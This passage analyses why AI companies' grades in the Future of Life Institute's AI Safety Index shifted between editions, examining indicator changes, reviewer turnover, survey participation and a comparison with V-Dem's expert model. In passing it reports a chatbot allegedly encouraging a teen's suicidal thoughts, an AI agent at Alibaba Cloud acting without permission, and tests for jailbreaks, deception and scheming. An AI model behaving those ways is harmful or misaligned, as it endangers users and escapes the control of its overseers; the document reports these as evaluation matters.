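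Google DeepMind's case is less clear. It answered FLI's survey for the first time that winter, which should have helped, but its grade still fell from a B to a C. The added indicators would explain the drop if it averaged around a D on them. FLI told Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws, but did not recommend that it sign the EU code, a recommendation it made to Meta and the Chinese developers. Reviewers may have weighted lobbying more heavily than the other additions, as they had in the summer.

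Z.ai would have needed marks between a B- and a B+ on the added indicators, which seems high for a company that hadn't signed the EU code. xAI would have needed marks between a D+ and a C+, so the new list could account for its small drop.

The Superintelligence Statement is the most awkward of the new indicators, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued the statement. FLI is including evidence of whether companies agree with its own campaign in a safety grade. Its lists of company progress in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 don't mention any company endorsing the statement. Another of the ten indicators records whether companies answered FLI's survey.

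The statement probably had little effect on the grades. If reviewers had given this indicator a tenth of the domain's weight and an F to every company that hadn't endorsed the statement, such a company would have needed to average 4.11 on the other nine indicators, which is above an A, to get an A- for the domain. Anthropic kept its A-, and nothing in FLI's account of its progress suggests that it had endorsed the statement. Reviewers more likely gave the indicator much less than a tenth of the weight. It is still reasonable to object to the indicator, since a company could oppose a ban on superintelligence and share information very openly.

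### Current Harms in Winter 2025

In Winter 2025 FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack. One was a challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute on the Gray Swan Arena, in which attackers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The other was an evaluation by the technology company Cisco of automated jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. FLI explained that both were one-off exercises without a protocol it could repeat on newer models. It replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which cover jailbreaks, deception, overconfidence and help with bioweapons. This makes editions from Winter 2025 onward easier to compare with one another, but harder to compare with Summer 2025.

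The full reports on the two 2025 editions give the scores behind the letters in this domain.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change | Flagship model FLI listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.80) | C+ (2.43) | -0.37 | Claude 4 Opus, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C- (1.77) | -1.23 | o3, then GPT-5 |
| Meta | D+ (1.65) | D+ (1.33) | -0.32 | Llama 4 Maverick, then none named |
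| Z.ai | D (1.00) | D (1.00) | 0 | GLM-4, then GLM-4.6 |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | +0.82 | R1 both times |

The Summer 2025 scorecard lists DeepSeek's grade as a D, but its score of 0.85 is a D- under FLI's rounding rule, and FLI's chapter on the domain also lists a D-.

OpenAI's score fell by far more than the new list can explain. Reviewers had praised the company's progress on robustness, so removing the two tests may well have lowered its score. But even if it had earned an A+ on both of those tests and an F on the new benchmarks, its score with equal weights would have dropped from 3.00 to 2.20, not to the 1.77 it received.

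The more likely cause is harm to users. In August 2025 the press was covering a lawsuit in which Adam Raine's family accused ChatGPT of encouraging his suicidal thoughts. FLI had no indicator for such incidents at the time, but in its Winter 2025 report it advised OpenAI to do more to prevent "AI psychosis and suicide" and to be less adversarial toward alleged victims. Tegan Maharaj, who has served on the panel for all four editions, said that chatbots "encourage kids to kill themselves". Reviewers seem to have used their own discretion to count this harm before FLI had an indicator for it.

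OpenAI's switch from o3 to GPT-5 could also have contributed, if GPT-5 did worse on the benchmarks, but FLI's commentary on the domain doesn't mention this as a reason. The company's earlier grades are another reason for caution, because OpenAI had scored 1.68 in December 2024, close to its winter score, and the B in between was the exception. News about suicides may explain why OpenAI lost the B, but not why its grade had risen to a B in the first place.

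Anthropic's smaller fall was clearly caused by a change in its conduct. It had been the only company that didn't train on users' conversations by default, but it changed this policy in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute said this contributed to the lower score. Going from an A+ to an F on one of seven equally weighted indicators would lower the score by 0.61 points, so privacy alone could account for the 0.37-point fall.

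DeepSeek's score nearly doubled even though FLI assessed the same flagship model, R1. In the summer, reviewers had noted the model's particularly high failure rates under attack, and FLI had told the company to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". If all indicators had equal weight, removing the Fs on two tests would raise DeepSeek's score from 0.85 to 1.13, which is about a third of its actual gain. If the two tests had made up half of a reviewer's mark, removing them would raise it to 1.70 and account for the entire gain.

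Reviewers also praised China's mandatory watermarking of AI content, which probably helped DeepSeek. But Z.ai is subject to the same rules and its score didn't move, so watermarking is unlikely to be the main explanation. DeepSeek's rise in this domain probably came largely from a change in measurement. Google DeepMind also kept the same flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its score fell by 0.40, which is further evidence that scores in this domain can change considerably without a new model.

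### Current Harms in Summer 2026

FLI added two indicators to the domain in Summer 2026. Major Safety Incidents & Response covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company dealt with them. Military Use of AI covers a company's defense work and the safeguards around it. The domain had focused mainly on how a company's model performs on tests, but both new indicators are more about the company's behavior.

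Four companies' grades rose and two fell. The table shows what each company would have needed on the two new indicators for those indicators alone to explain its new grade.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average needed on the two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.43) | B- | At least 3.65 |
| OpenAI | C- (1.77) | C | At least 2.81 |
| Z.ai | D (1.00) | C- | At least 4.15 |
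| Alibaba Cloud | D+ (1.43) | C- | At least 2.65 |
| Meta | D+ (1.33) | D- | Two Fs would give 1.03, a D |
| DeepSeek | D+ (1.67) | D- | Two Fs would give 1.30, a D+ |

The new indicators explain Meta's fall better than any other company's. Two Fs on the new topics would have lowered its score to within 0.04 points of a D-, and a reviewer who gave those topics slightly more than equal weight would have lowered it to a D-. The Future of Life Institute reported that one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding and incidents with sexual companion chatbots.

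DeepSeek's fall needs another explanation. FLI noted its poor benchmark results, but the benchmarks were already in the domain. FLI also mentioned US allegations that DeepSeek supports the Chinese military, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud face the same allegations and both rose. Both companies have publicly denied the allegations.

The rises at Anthropic and OpenAI are surprising at first, because FLI's commentary on the new topics is mostly critical of both. Reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance but criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. They cited the Raine case against OpenAI. These comments don't fit an average on the two additions of about a B+ or better for Anthropic, or a B- or better for OpenAI.

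Better benchmark results are a more plausible reason, since FLI noted that these two companies scored best. Both had also released newer models since the previous edition. FLI named the same four benchmarks in both editions, but the Center for AI Safety's set draws on evaluations that are still under development, so results under the same name may not come from exactly the same test. In its commentary, FLI doesn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of changes in the benchmarks or in how reviewers used them.

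Reviewers may also have already marked OpenAI down for suicides in Winter 2025, in which case the new incidents indicator gave them little reason to do so again. Adding an indicator has less effect when reviewers already take its topic into account.

Reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark performance "stronger than expected" and credited it with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The company's rise could have come from either the old indicators or the new ones. Z.ai's rise is harder to explain, because it would have needed close to an A+ on both new indicators and FLI gives no reason for the improvement in its commentary on the domain. In Winter 2025, FLI told Z.ai to improve its benchmark results substantially, so a better model may be the cause.

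Under the military indicator, reviewers in Summer 2026 could also mark a company down for decisions that predated the Winter 2025 edition, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use at various points between 2024 and 2026. A lower grade on this topic would not necessarily mean that the company had changed its policy in the seven months between the two editions.

One reviewer described the Current Harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI wrote in Summer 2026 that it intends to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure, such as damage to users' independent thinking, effects on education and environmental harm. If it adds any of these, the next edition's grades in this domain will again be based on a different set of harms from the previous edition's.

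## Changes in the review panel and how strictly it marks

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has used the same six indicators for Risk Assessment since Summer 2025. Over that period, Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade went from a C+ to a B and back to a C+, and DeepSeek's went from an F to a D and back to an F. Changes to the list of indicators can't explain these shifts, but the reviewers changed over the same period, and those who stayed may have changed their standards.

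### Who has sat on the panel

Eleven people have graded companies for the Index, four of them in every edition.

| Reviewer | Affiliation | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode, a youth advocacy group | yes | yes | yes | yes |
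| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jessica Newman | UC Berkeley | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | yes | – | – | – |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | – | yes | yes | – |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison | – | – | yes | yes |
| Yi Zeng | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | – | – | yes | yes |
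| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | – | – | – | yes |
| Panel size | | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The Future of Life Institute recruited the first panel mainly from universities rather than industry, to reduce conflicts of interest. Bengio then stepped back for lack of time, and Hadfield-Menell replaced him. Kasirzadeh paused her work on the Index and has not been on a panel since. Nobody else left before Winter 2025, when Li and Zeng joined.

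In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the panel "largely unchanged" and thanked Trager as its new member. That is fair by headcount, since six of the seven reviewers had also graded in Winter 2025. But FLI didn't mention in that paragraph that Hadfield-Menell and Newman had left, and Newman had been on all three earlier panels.

### How one reviewer can move a grade

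Reviewer severity is how strictly a reviewer marks the same evidence compared with other reviewers, or with their own marking in an earlier edition. Suppose that four reviewers mark an invented company's risk assessment. Three give it a C, and the fourth, who is strict, gives it a D:

(2.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 1.75, a C-

Before the next edition, the strict reviewer leaves. A lenient one takes over, reads exactly the same evidence and gives the company a B:

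(2.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 3.0) / 4 = 2.25, a C

The domain score has risen by 0.5 points and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.08. If the company's overall score was 2.25 before, it is now 2.33, and its grade has gone from a C to a C+. If the same two people had marked all six domains this way, the overall score would have risen by the full 0.5 points.

With only two reviewers in the domain, the same replacement would raise the domain score by one point and the overall score by 0.17.

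### How many people mark a domain

Not every reviewer marks every domain, so the group marking a domain can change even when the panel stays the same. A reviewer might mark Risk Assessment in one edition and skip it in the next. FLI doesn't publish how many reviewers marked each domain in the later editions, but readers can make a good guess from the domain scores.

Every letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, such as 2.3 or 2.7. Rounded to two decimals, the average of two grades therefore always ends in 0 or 5, and the average of three ends in 0, 3 or 7.

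For Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute published 35 scores in the five domains other than Existential Safety, and all 35 end in 0 or 5. Five are zeros, which a group of any size could produce. For the other 30, the number of reviewers matters, because two reviewers per domain would always produce scores ending in 0 or 5, while four would do so only about half the time. The most likely explanation is that only two of the six panel members marked each of these domains. In Existential Safety, scores such as 0.67 and 0.23 fit a group of three.

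Information Sharing may have had only one reviewer that summer, since all seven scores exactly match the value of a letter grade. Two reviewers who nearly always agreed could also have produced these scores. If there was only one reviewer, DeepSeek's F in that domain, which became a C- in the winter, was one person's judgment.

These estimates assume that each reviewer in a group marked every company and used only FLI's letters. They are consistent with the next report, Winter 2025, in which FLI wrote that it calculated a domain score only if at least three panelists had marked the domain. FLI didn't mention a minimum in the Summer 2025 or Summer 2026 reports.

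By the same calculation, at least four reviewers marked Risk Assessment in Winter 2025, at least three marked Current Harms and at least six marked Safety Frameworks. The number marking Risk Assessment had therefore probably at least doubled, although the whole panel had grown only from six to eight.

### Risk Assessment rises and falls

The table shows the grades in Risk Assessment, with scores where FLI published them. The last column shows the average mark that new reviewers would have needed to give to cause the Winter 2025 rise on their own. It assumes that two reviewers marked the domain in the summer, and that in the winter both gave the same marks again and four others joined them.

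| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average needed from four new markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.50) | B (3.18) | C+ | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.20) | B (3.00) | C+ | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.80) | C+ (2.68) | C+ | 3.1 |
| Z.ai | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | F | 2.1 |
| xAI | F (0) | D (1.18) | D- | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D (1.00) | F | 1.5 |
| Meta | D (1.00) | D (1.18) | D+ | 1.3 |
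| Alibaba Cloud | – | D (1.00) | F | – |

These averages are all plausible. Four new reviewers who thought the leading companies deserved about a B+, and the others somewhere between a D and a C, could have produced the whole rise even if no company had changed and the earlier reviewers had marked as before. This doesn't show that it happened this way, but the possibility makes the rise in grades weak evidence of better risk assessment.

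All seven companies gained points in the domain, 0.84 on average, and these gains account for more than half of the average 0.24-point rise in their overall scores.

FLI reported conduct that could explain some of the gains. xAI and Z.ai had both shared more about how they assess risk. In the summer, FLI had found no dangerous-capability tests for xAI's Grok 3 or Z.ai's GLM-4. Z.ai was now the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, and it had its models tested externally before using them widely within the company. Both companies deserved a better grade than in the summer, but not necessarily an increase of more than a full point.

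DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 1.00, although FLI assessed the same model, R1, in both editions. In the summer, FLI found no tests of whether R1 could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and no tests for scheming. In the winter, it was still urging DeepSeek to set up a risk-assessment process and publish "basic model evaluations". FLI praised DeepSeek's employees for being more open about risks, but that has little to do with testing a model.

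Its score for Safety Frameworks also rose, from 0 to 0.55, though it had no published framework in either edition. The letter grade was F both times, so the change isn't visible on the scorecard. In both domains, the winter reviewers were apparently more generous than the summer reviewers to a company with almost nothing to show.

All three Chinese companies then fell to an F in Risk Assessment in Summer 2026. FLI explains only that companies other than the top three, Meta and xAI offered "little to no substance to assess". That description could also have fit DeepSeek's evidence in Winter 2025. If the later grading sheets still defined an F as the first edition did, for a company that had not seriously engaged in assessing risk, then DeepSeek's two Fs look right and its D in Winter 2025 looks like the anomaly.

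Z.ai's fall from a D+ is harder to explain. FLI didn't report that the company had stopped allowing outside evaluators to publish freely. FLI still called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some measures against threats from internal use of its models. However, FLI wrote that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal deployment, which suggests that Z.ai had either stopped disclosing this or disclosed it in a form that FLI no longer counted. Less disclosure would be a change in conduct, but it only weakly explains a drop of at least 0.8 points.

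Risk Assessment contributed 0.17 points of DeepSeek's 0.65-point overall gain in Winter 2025, and 0.19 of Z.ai's 0.50. In Summer 2026 it lowered DeepSeek's overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17 points, and Z.ai's by between 0.13 and 0.25. Z.ai's overall score fell by 0.24 in total, as a better grade in Current Harms partly offset its losses.

The grades of the leading American companies changed in a similar way. OpenAI fell from a B to a C+ even though FLI praised its "strong external testing" and ranked it first in the domain. Reviewers objected that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's model only after a period of broad internal use. They may not have known this before, but it is a minor reason to mark down the company with the widest range of tests. Meta's rise to a D+ is easier to explain by its conduct, since FLI reported that it had carried out more internal and external evaluations.

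### Anthropic's missing uplift trial

Anthropic got a better grade in Winter 2025 even though FLI reported that one of the six indicators had got worse. In the summer, Anthropic was the only company with a human uplift trial, an experiment testing whether Claude 4 Opus made people better at acquiring bioweapons. In the winter, FLI found no such trial for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported in its detailed findings that no company had conducted one.

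Suppose the reviewers had weighted all six indicators equally, given Anthropic an A for the trial in the summer, and given it an F for having none in the winter. For its score to rise from 2.50 to 3.18, its average on the other five indicators would have had to rise from 2.2 to 3.8, or from a C to an A-. That is hard to believe, because one of those five is independent review of safety evaluations, and FLI reported in the winter edition that no company had secured a truly independent review. Either the reviewers gave the trial very little weight or they marked the other indicators more generously than the summer group had.

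The lack of an uplift trial can't explain the later fall to a C+ either, because the trial was missing in both editions. In Summer 2026, FLI worded the finding more narrowly, writing that no company conducts uplift trials "for the flagship models selected for this index". Under this reading, a company that ran a trial on a different model would get no credit, so the choice of flagship can also affect the grade.

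In Summer 2026, one reviewer criticized Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", while another praised its tests for scheming and autonomous research. The lack of an audit was not new, and Anthropic seems to have lost most of a letter grade for weaknesses that FLI had already described when the company got the B.

### Four explanations for the changes

New reviewers could have caused the rise, as the table shows, but they are a less likely cause of the fall. If all eight panel members marked Z.ai in Winter 2025, their marks added up to 12.0. Its F in Summer 2026 means that the seven marks then added up to less than 4.9. If the six reviewers who stayed had not changed their marks, the two who left, Hadfield-Menell and Newman, would have to have given Z.ai more than 3.55 on average, even if the new reviewer, Trager, gave it an F. That is above a B+ and higher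 than Anthropic's average of 3.18 in the same domain.

A change of reviewers could explain Z.ai's fall if a smaller group marked the domain. Suppose that only four people marked it in the winter, including both of those who left, and that the other two marked it again in 2026 together with Trager. The two who left would then have needed to average only about a C. FLI doesn't disclose who marked the domain, so it is unclear whether a change of reviewers can explain the fall.

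The reviewers who stayed may also have become stricter. The Summer 2026 comments are harsh. One criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", and FLI described a critique of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. But the winter comments had also criticized narrow testing and a lack of independence. If the same people wrote both sets of comments, they mainly gave old complaints more weight.

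In Summer 2026, Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- in Safety Frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rose in Existential Safety, so the panel doesn't seem to have become stricter about everything. If reviewers did become stricter, the change was probably mainly among those marking Risk Assessment, or on the matters that this domain covers.

Newer models could justify stricter marking. By the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Tests that were adequate for a weaker model may be inadequate for one like this, so a company that repeats them can deserve a lower grade even on an absolute scale. Releasing a more dangerous model without better tests is arguably a change in conduct. However, the arrival of newer models doesn't explain the earlier rise in grades well. Most companies' flagships were also newer in Winter 2025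 than in Summer 2025, and grades went up. Google DeepMind, which kept the same flagship, gained 0.88 points, more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

FLI also gave reviewers more legal context. In Winter 2025 it added summaries of Chinese regulation and a comparison with the EU's AI code of practice. The summaries may have helped the Chinese companies, but they can't explain why the American companies' grades rose, and FLI kept them in Summer 2026, when the Chinese companies' grades fell. The EU comparison was more likely to have lowered grades, since reviewers pointed out that companies didn't meet the code's standards for independent oversight. In Summer 2026, FLI added state laws from California, New York and Illinois. These might have made reviewers more demanding toward American companies, but that wouldn't explain why Z.ai, a Chinese company, fell furthest.

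The most likely explanation is that real progress at xAI and Z.ai and a larger, more generous review panel raised the winter grades, and stricter marking then lowered most of them. The evidence for a change in marking is strongest for DeepSeek, because FLI reported hardly any relevant change in the company's conduct.

### Existential Safety as a comparison

Existential Safety has also kept the same indicators since Summer 2025, but its grades have moved much less.

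| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D (1.00) | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | F (0.67) | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.77) | D | D |
| Meta | F (0.33) | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.23) | F | F |
| Z.ai | F (0) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F |

No company's Existential Safety score fell between any two editions, whereas Risk Assessment scores rose and then fell. DeepSeek's overall score in Winter 2025 implies that it scored at most about 0.25 points in Existential Safety, so it gained no more than that in this domain while gaining a full point in Risk Assessment. The whole panel therefore can't simply have become a point more generous.

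Reviewers may have had less to disagree about in this domain. In Summer 2025 one wrote that "literally none of the companies" had a coherent plan for what would happen if they built human-level AI. A year later, FLI reported that panelists considered the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". A strict and a lenient reviewer can more easily agree that a plan is missing than agree on the quality of a long technical document. The reviewers marking this domain may also have changed less. Russell and Krueger both specialize in the control of advanced AI and have been on every panel, so FLI has probably assigned them this domain each time, though it doesn't say so.

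The stability is partly due to the wide band for an F, which could hide real movement among the weaker companies. OpenAI's change is also larger than it first appears. FLI attributed OpenAI's F in Summer 2025 to a worsening safety culture and the loss of most of its researchers in the area. By Summer 2026 its score had risen from 0.67 to at least 1.30, while FLI credited it with calling for global institutions that could slow AI development. Reviewers may differ on whether such a call makes up for the lost researchers.

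### What the confidential marks hide

To remove the effect of changes in the panel, FLI could compare marks from only those reviewers who graded Risk Assessment in two consecutive editions. If their average for DeepSeek stayed at an F throughout, the D in Winter 2025 came from other reviewers. If their own marks rose and fell, the cause was a change in their expectations, the evidence or the company.

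Readers can't make this comparison because individual grades are confidential. They see one average for each company, and a change in an average has two parts:

change in score = change in what a typical reviewer would give + change in the group's leniency

Only the total is public, so readers can't tell how much each of the two parts contributed. The average also doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed. DeepSeek's 1.00 could mean that every reviewer gave it a D, or that half gave it an F and half a C. In the first case, the reviewers agreed on a standard, whereas in the second, the grade depended heavily on who was on the panel.

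Comparing companies gives limited evidence about whether reviewers became more lenient. If every reviewer became more lenient by the same amount, all scores would rise equally. In Winter 2025, the rises in Risk Assessment ranged from 0.18 for Meta to 1.18 for xAI, so uniform leniency can't fully explain them. But a reviewer might be more generous to companies that publish little than to those that publish a lot, which would change the gaps between companies as well as their scores.

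### How a democracy dataset handles strict and lenient experts

Political scientists have worked on the same problem at a much larger scale. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate aspects of politics in the countries they know, such as whether the government censors the media. For most questions, experts choose one of a few levels. Two experts may rate the same conditions differently, and the group of experts for a country changes over the years.

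V-Dem doesn't simply average the ratings. Pemstein, Marquardt, Tzelgov and colleagues (2018), in *The V-Dem Measurement Model*, describe a statistical model that estimates each expert's severity together with the state of each country. In simplified form:

probability that expert *r* gives a rating of *k* or lower = Φ(*τ*<sub>*rk*</sub> - *β*<sub>*r*</sub>*z*)

Here *z* is the country's true level in a given year, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The threshold *τ*<sub>*rk*</sub> is how good things must be before expert *r* rates above *k*, so a strict expert has high thresholds. *β*<sub>*r*</sub> measures how reliably the expert's ratings follow the true level. The model gives less weight to unreliable experts, and V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range with each estimate.

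V-Dem's model can be used to separate an expert's strictness from a country's bad governance only if experts rate some of the same cases. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries, and has experts rate short invented cases too. FLI's marks also overlap somewhat, because the same reviewers mark several companies and most return for the next edition. But its groups of reviewers are tiny, and any estimate of a reviewer's strictness from a handful of marks would be rough. V-Dem also shows that an index can publish more than averages while keeping its experts' names secret, since it releases their individual ratings under code numbers.

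Even with the model, researchers still disagree about some trends. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) questioned the widespread view that democracy has been declining around the world. They found little sign of a global decline over the past decade in indicators that need little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, although expert ratings did show one. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of the attention to democratic decline. They didn't claim to have proved this, and accepted that leaders might be undermining democracy in subtle ways that only expert judgment can detect.

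V-Dem scholars replied the same year. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt, Seim and colleagues (2024) argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means. A government can weaken the press and the courts and still occasionally lose an election. They also looked for growing bias among V-Dem's experts and found little evidence of it.

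The dispute matters for the AI Safety Index because a model like V-Dem's is best at correcting for differences between experts. If all the experts become stricter at the same time, their ratings look the same as if their standards had not changed and conditions had really worsened. Publishing every reviewer's marks would therefore show whether new reviewers had caused the fall in Risk Assessment, but not whether the remaining reviewers were right to mark more harshly. To check that, readers would need facts that require little judgment, like those Little and Meng used for elections. The domain has at least one such fact, which is whether a company ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In Winter 2025, Anthropic's record on this got worse while its grade improved.

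## Changes in the evidence, including the company survey

A company's grade can change between editions because reviewers read different evidence, even if their standards stay the same. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compiles a new evidence file for each edition, with a new cut-off date and, since Winter 2025, more background on the law. The file also depends on which companies choose to answer FLI's survey.

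| Edition | Evidence cut-off | Survey questions | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | November 27, 2024 | 85 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| Summer 2025 | June 24, 2025 | 34 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek |
| Winter 2025 | November 8, 2025 | 34 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
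| Summer 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 35 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |

Z.ai is the only company that has answered the survey every time. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied only by pointing to material they had already published, and that OpenAI decided not to support the project.

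FLI counts 34 questions in the Summer 2025 survey and 35 in the Summer 2026 survey, but the sections of each add up to one fewer. The larger change came after the first edition, when FLI cut the survey by more than half and dropped whole topics, such as cybersecurity and current harms.

Cumming announced in the Winter 2025 press release that five companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, so the statement is true only if it means that no earlier survey had as many as five respondents.

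### What a cut-off leaves for the next edition

An event after the cut-off can count only toward the next edition. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assessed xAI's Grok 3 and noted that the grades did not reflect the release of Grok 4, which became the company's flagship for the winter edition. OpenAI's commitment to sign the EU's code of practice also came too late for the summer edition. By the winter edition, FLI had made signing the code an indicator.

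The Winter 2025 edition also left out the newest models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which came out between the evidence cut-off and publication. A company's grade could therefore rise in July 2026 because of something it did in November 2025, a few days after that cut-off.

A company can also earn credit twice for nearly the same step. FLI listed Anthropic's promise to publish its whistleblowing policy as progress in Winter 2025, and the published policy counted in Summer 2026.

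The time since the previous cut-off also varies, from about four and a half months for the Winter 2025 edition to about seven for Summer 2025 and Summer 2026. Companies had the least time to change their practices before the winter edition, yet that was when all seven common companies gained points in Risk Assessment. This is another reason to suspect that changes in marking contributed to those gains.

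The cut-off applies to FLI's evidence file, but reviewers grade afterward and may have read more recent news. The file itself may also include some later evidence. In Summer 2026, OpenAI earned credit for calling for global institutions. The introduction to that edition's report cites an OpenAI post from June 8 as evidence that the company supports the option of slowing down. If that post was the call in question, OpenAI got credit for something it did five days after the cut-off.

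### How an answer can raise a grade

Whether a company answered the survey is an indicator in the Information Sharing domain. In the Summer 2025 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute (2025) entered either "None" or "Survey response submitted" with a link to the full answers for each company, so a company could get a good entry on this indicator just by replying.

In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute instead lowered the Transparency & Communication grade by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey, and advised reviewers not to count participation a second time. xAI and Zhipu AI, which had answered the survey, both got a C, the highest grade in that domain. Anthropic got a D+, with a score of 1.63.

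FLI didn't define a grade step. If a step meant a full letter, the penalty lowered a company's score by one point in the domain and 0.17 points overall. Without it, Anthropic's overall score would have been about 2.30, at the boundary for a C+, instead of 2.13. If a step meant something like the difference between a C and a C-, the penalty lowered the overall score by about 0.05 points. FLI had dropped the penalty by Summer 2025, when Anthropic again did not answer the survey but got an A- (3.70) in Information Sharing. The end of the penalty could account for up to half of Anthropic's two-point gain in the domain.

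Survey answers can also give reviewers information that helps a company in other domains. Since Summer 2025, FLI has asked about whistleblowing policies, external testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. About half of the questions are about whistleblowing, as are three of the four remaining indicators in Governance & Accountability. A company that keeps its whistleblowing policy private can still get credit in that domain by describing the policy to FLI.

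In a similar case in the first edition, Zhipu AI reported in the survey that it watermarked its output, although FLI found no description of this on the company's website. After FLI dropped the questions on current harms, companies could no longer earn credit in that way.

Candid answers can also count against a company. In Winter 2025, reviewers criticized the lack of independent oversight of safety testing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which had all answered the survey, acknowledged limits on what outside testers could publish before release. Google DeepMind also disclosed that it paid its testers. For Summer 2026, FLI added questions about companies' financial and commercial ties to their testers, so companies that answer fully may now reveal more weaknesses than those that don't reply.

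### What happened when Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered

Anthropic answered the survey for the first time in Winter 2025, and its overall score rose by 0.03 points. This is only weak evidence against a large survey effect, because larger gains and losses in individual domains could hide one. Anthropic gained 0.68 points in Risk Assessment and 0.50 in Safety Frameworks, but lost 0.88 in Governance & Accountability and 0.37 in Current Harms.

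Information Sharing is a better test. Anthropic's score there rose from 3.70 to 3.74, so going from no answer to a full answer made almost no visible difference. The earlier score also limits how much the survey can have counted. Suppose that reviewers gave Anthropic an F for not answering in Summer 2025 and weighted the six indicators equally. The other five would then have needed to average

3.70 × 6 / 5 = 4.44,

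which is higher than an A+. Even if Anthropic had deserved an A+ on everything else, an F for the survey could have carried no more than 14% of the weight. If the other indicators had averaged an A, it would have been about 7.5%. Reviewers therefore either gave the survey little weight or did not treat silence as a failure.

Google DeepMind, which also answered the survey for the first time that winter, fell from a B to a C in Information Sharing but rose from 1.00 to 1.80 in Governance & Accountability. FLI had moved lobbying out of the governance domain. If reviewers had given Google DeepMind an F for lobbying, removing that mark would have raised its score to 1.25, which leaves about half a point of the increase unexplained.

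The survey is a plausible explanation for the rest. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers were so detailed that it got the highest overall assessment of governance quality. Anthropic also shared more about its policy, but its governance score still fell. Survey answers may help most when a company has a reasonable policy that reviewers previously knew little about.

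### New practices, newly disclosed practices and silence

A survey answer can show that a company has started doing something new. For example, Meta carried out more internal and external evaluations before the Summer 2026 edition. If it reported them to FLI, a better grade would reflect both better practice and better evidence.

A company may instead describe something it has done for years. On the Winter 2025 web page, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google DeepMind had improved its governance mechanisms "by sharing details about its whistleblower policy". Those details let outsiders compare the policy with others and notice if the company broke it, but employees were not necessarily better protected than before.

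If a company doesn't say whether it has a practice, reviewers may conclude that it doesn't. This is reasonable because FLI wants the Index to encourage disclosure, and if it assumed that silent companies had adequate policies, a company with a bad policy would do best to say nothing. But when a company stops answering, reviewers have less reason to give it credit for its policies, even if those policies haven't changed.

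### Meta and xAI in Summer 2026

Meta answered the survey for the first time in Summer 2026, and xAI failed to answer for the first time. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and it moved up two places, while xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Because FLI published exact domain scores only for the winter edition, the table shows the range of possible changes in each domain score, given the new letter grade.

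| Domain | Meta, Winter to Summer | Meta's change | xAI, Winter to Summer | xAI's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
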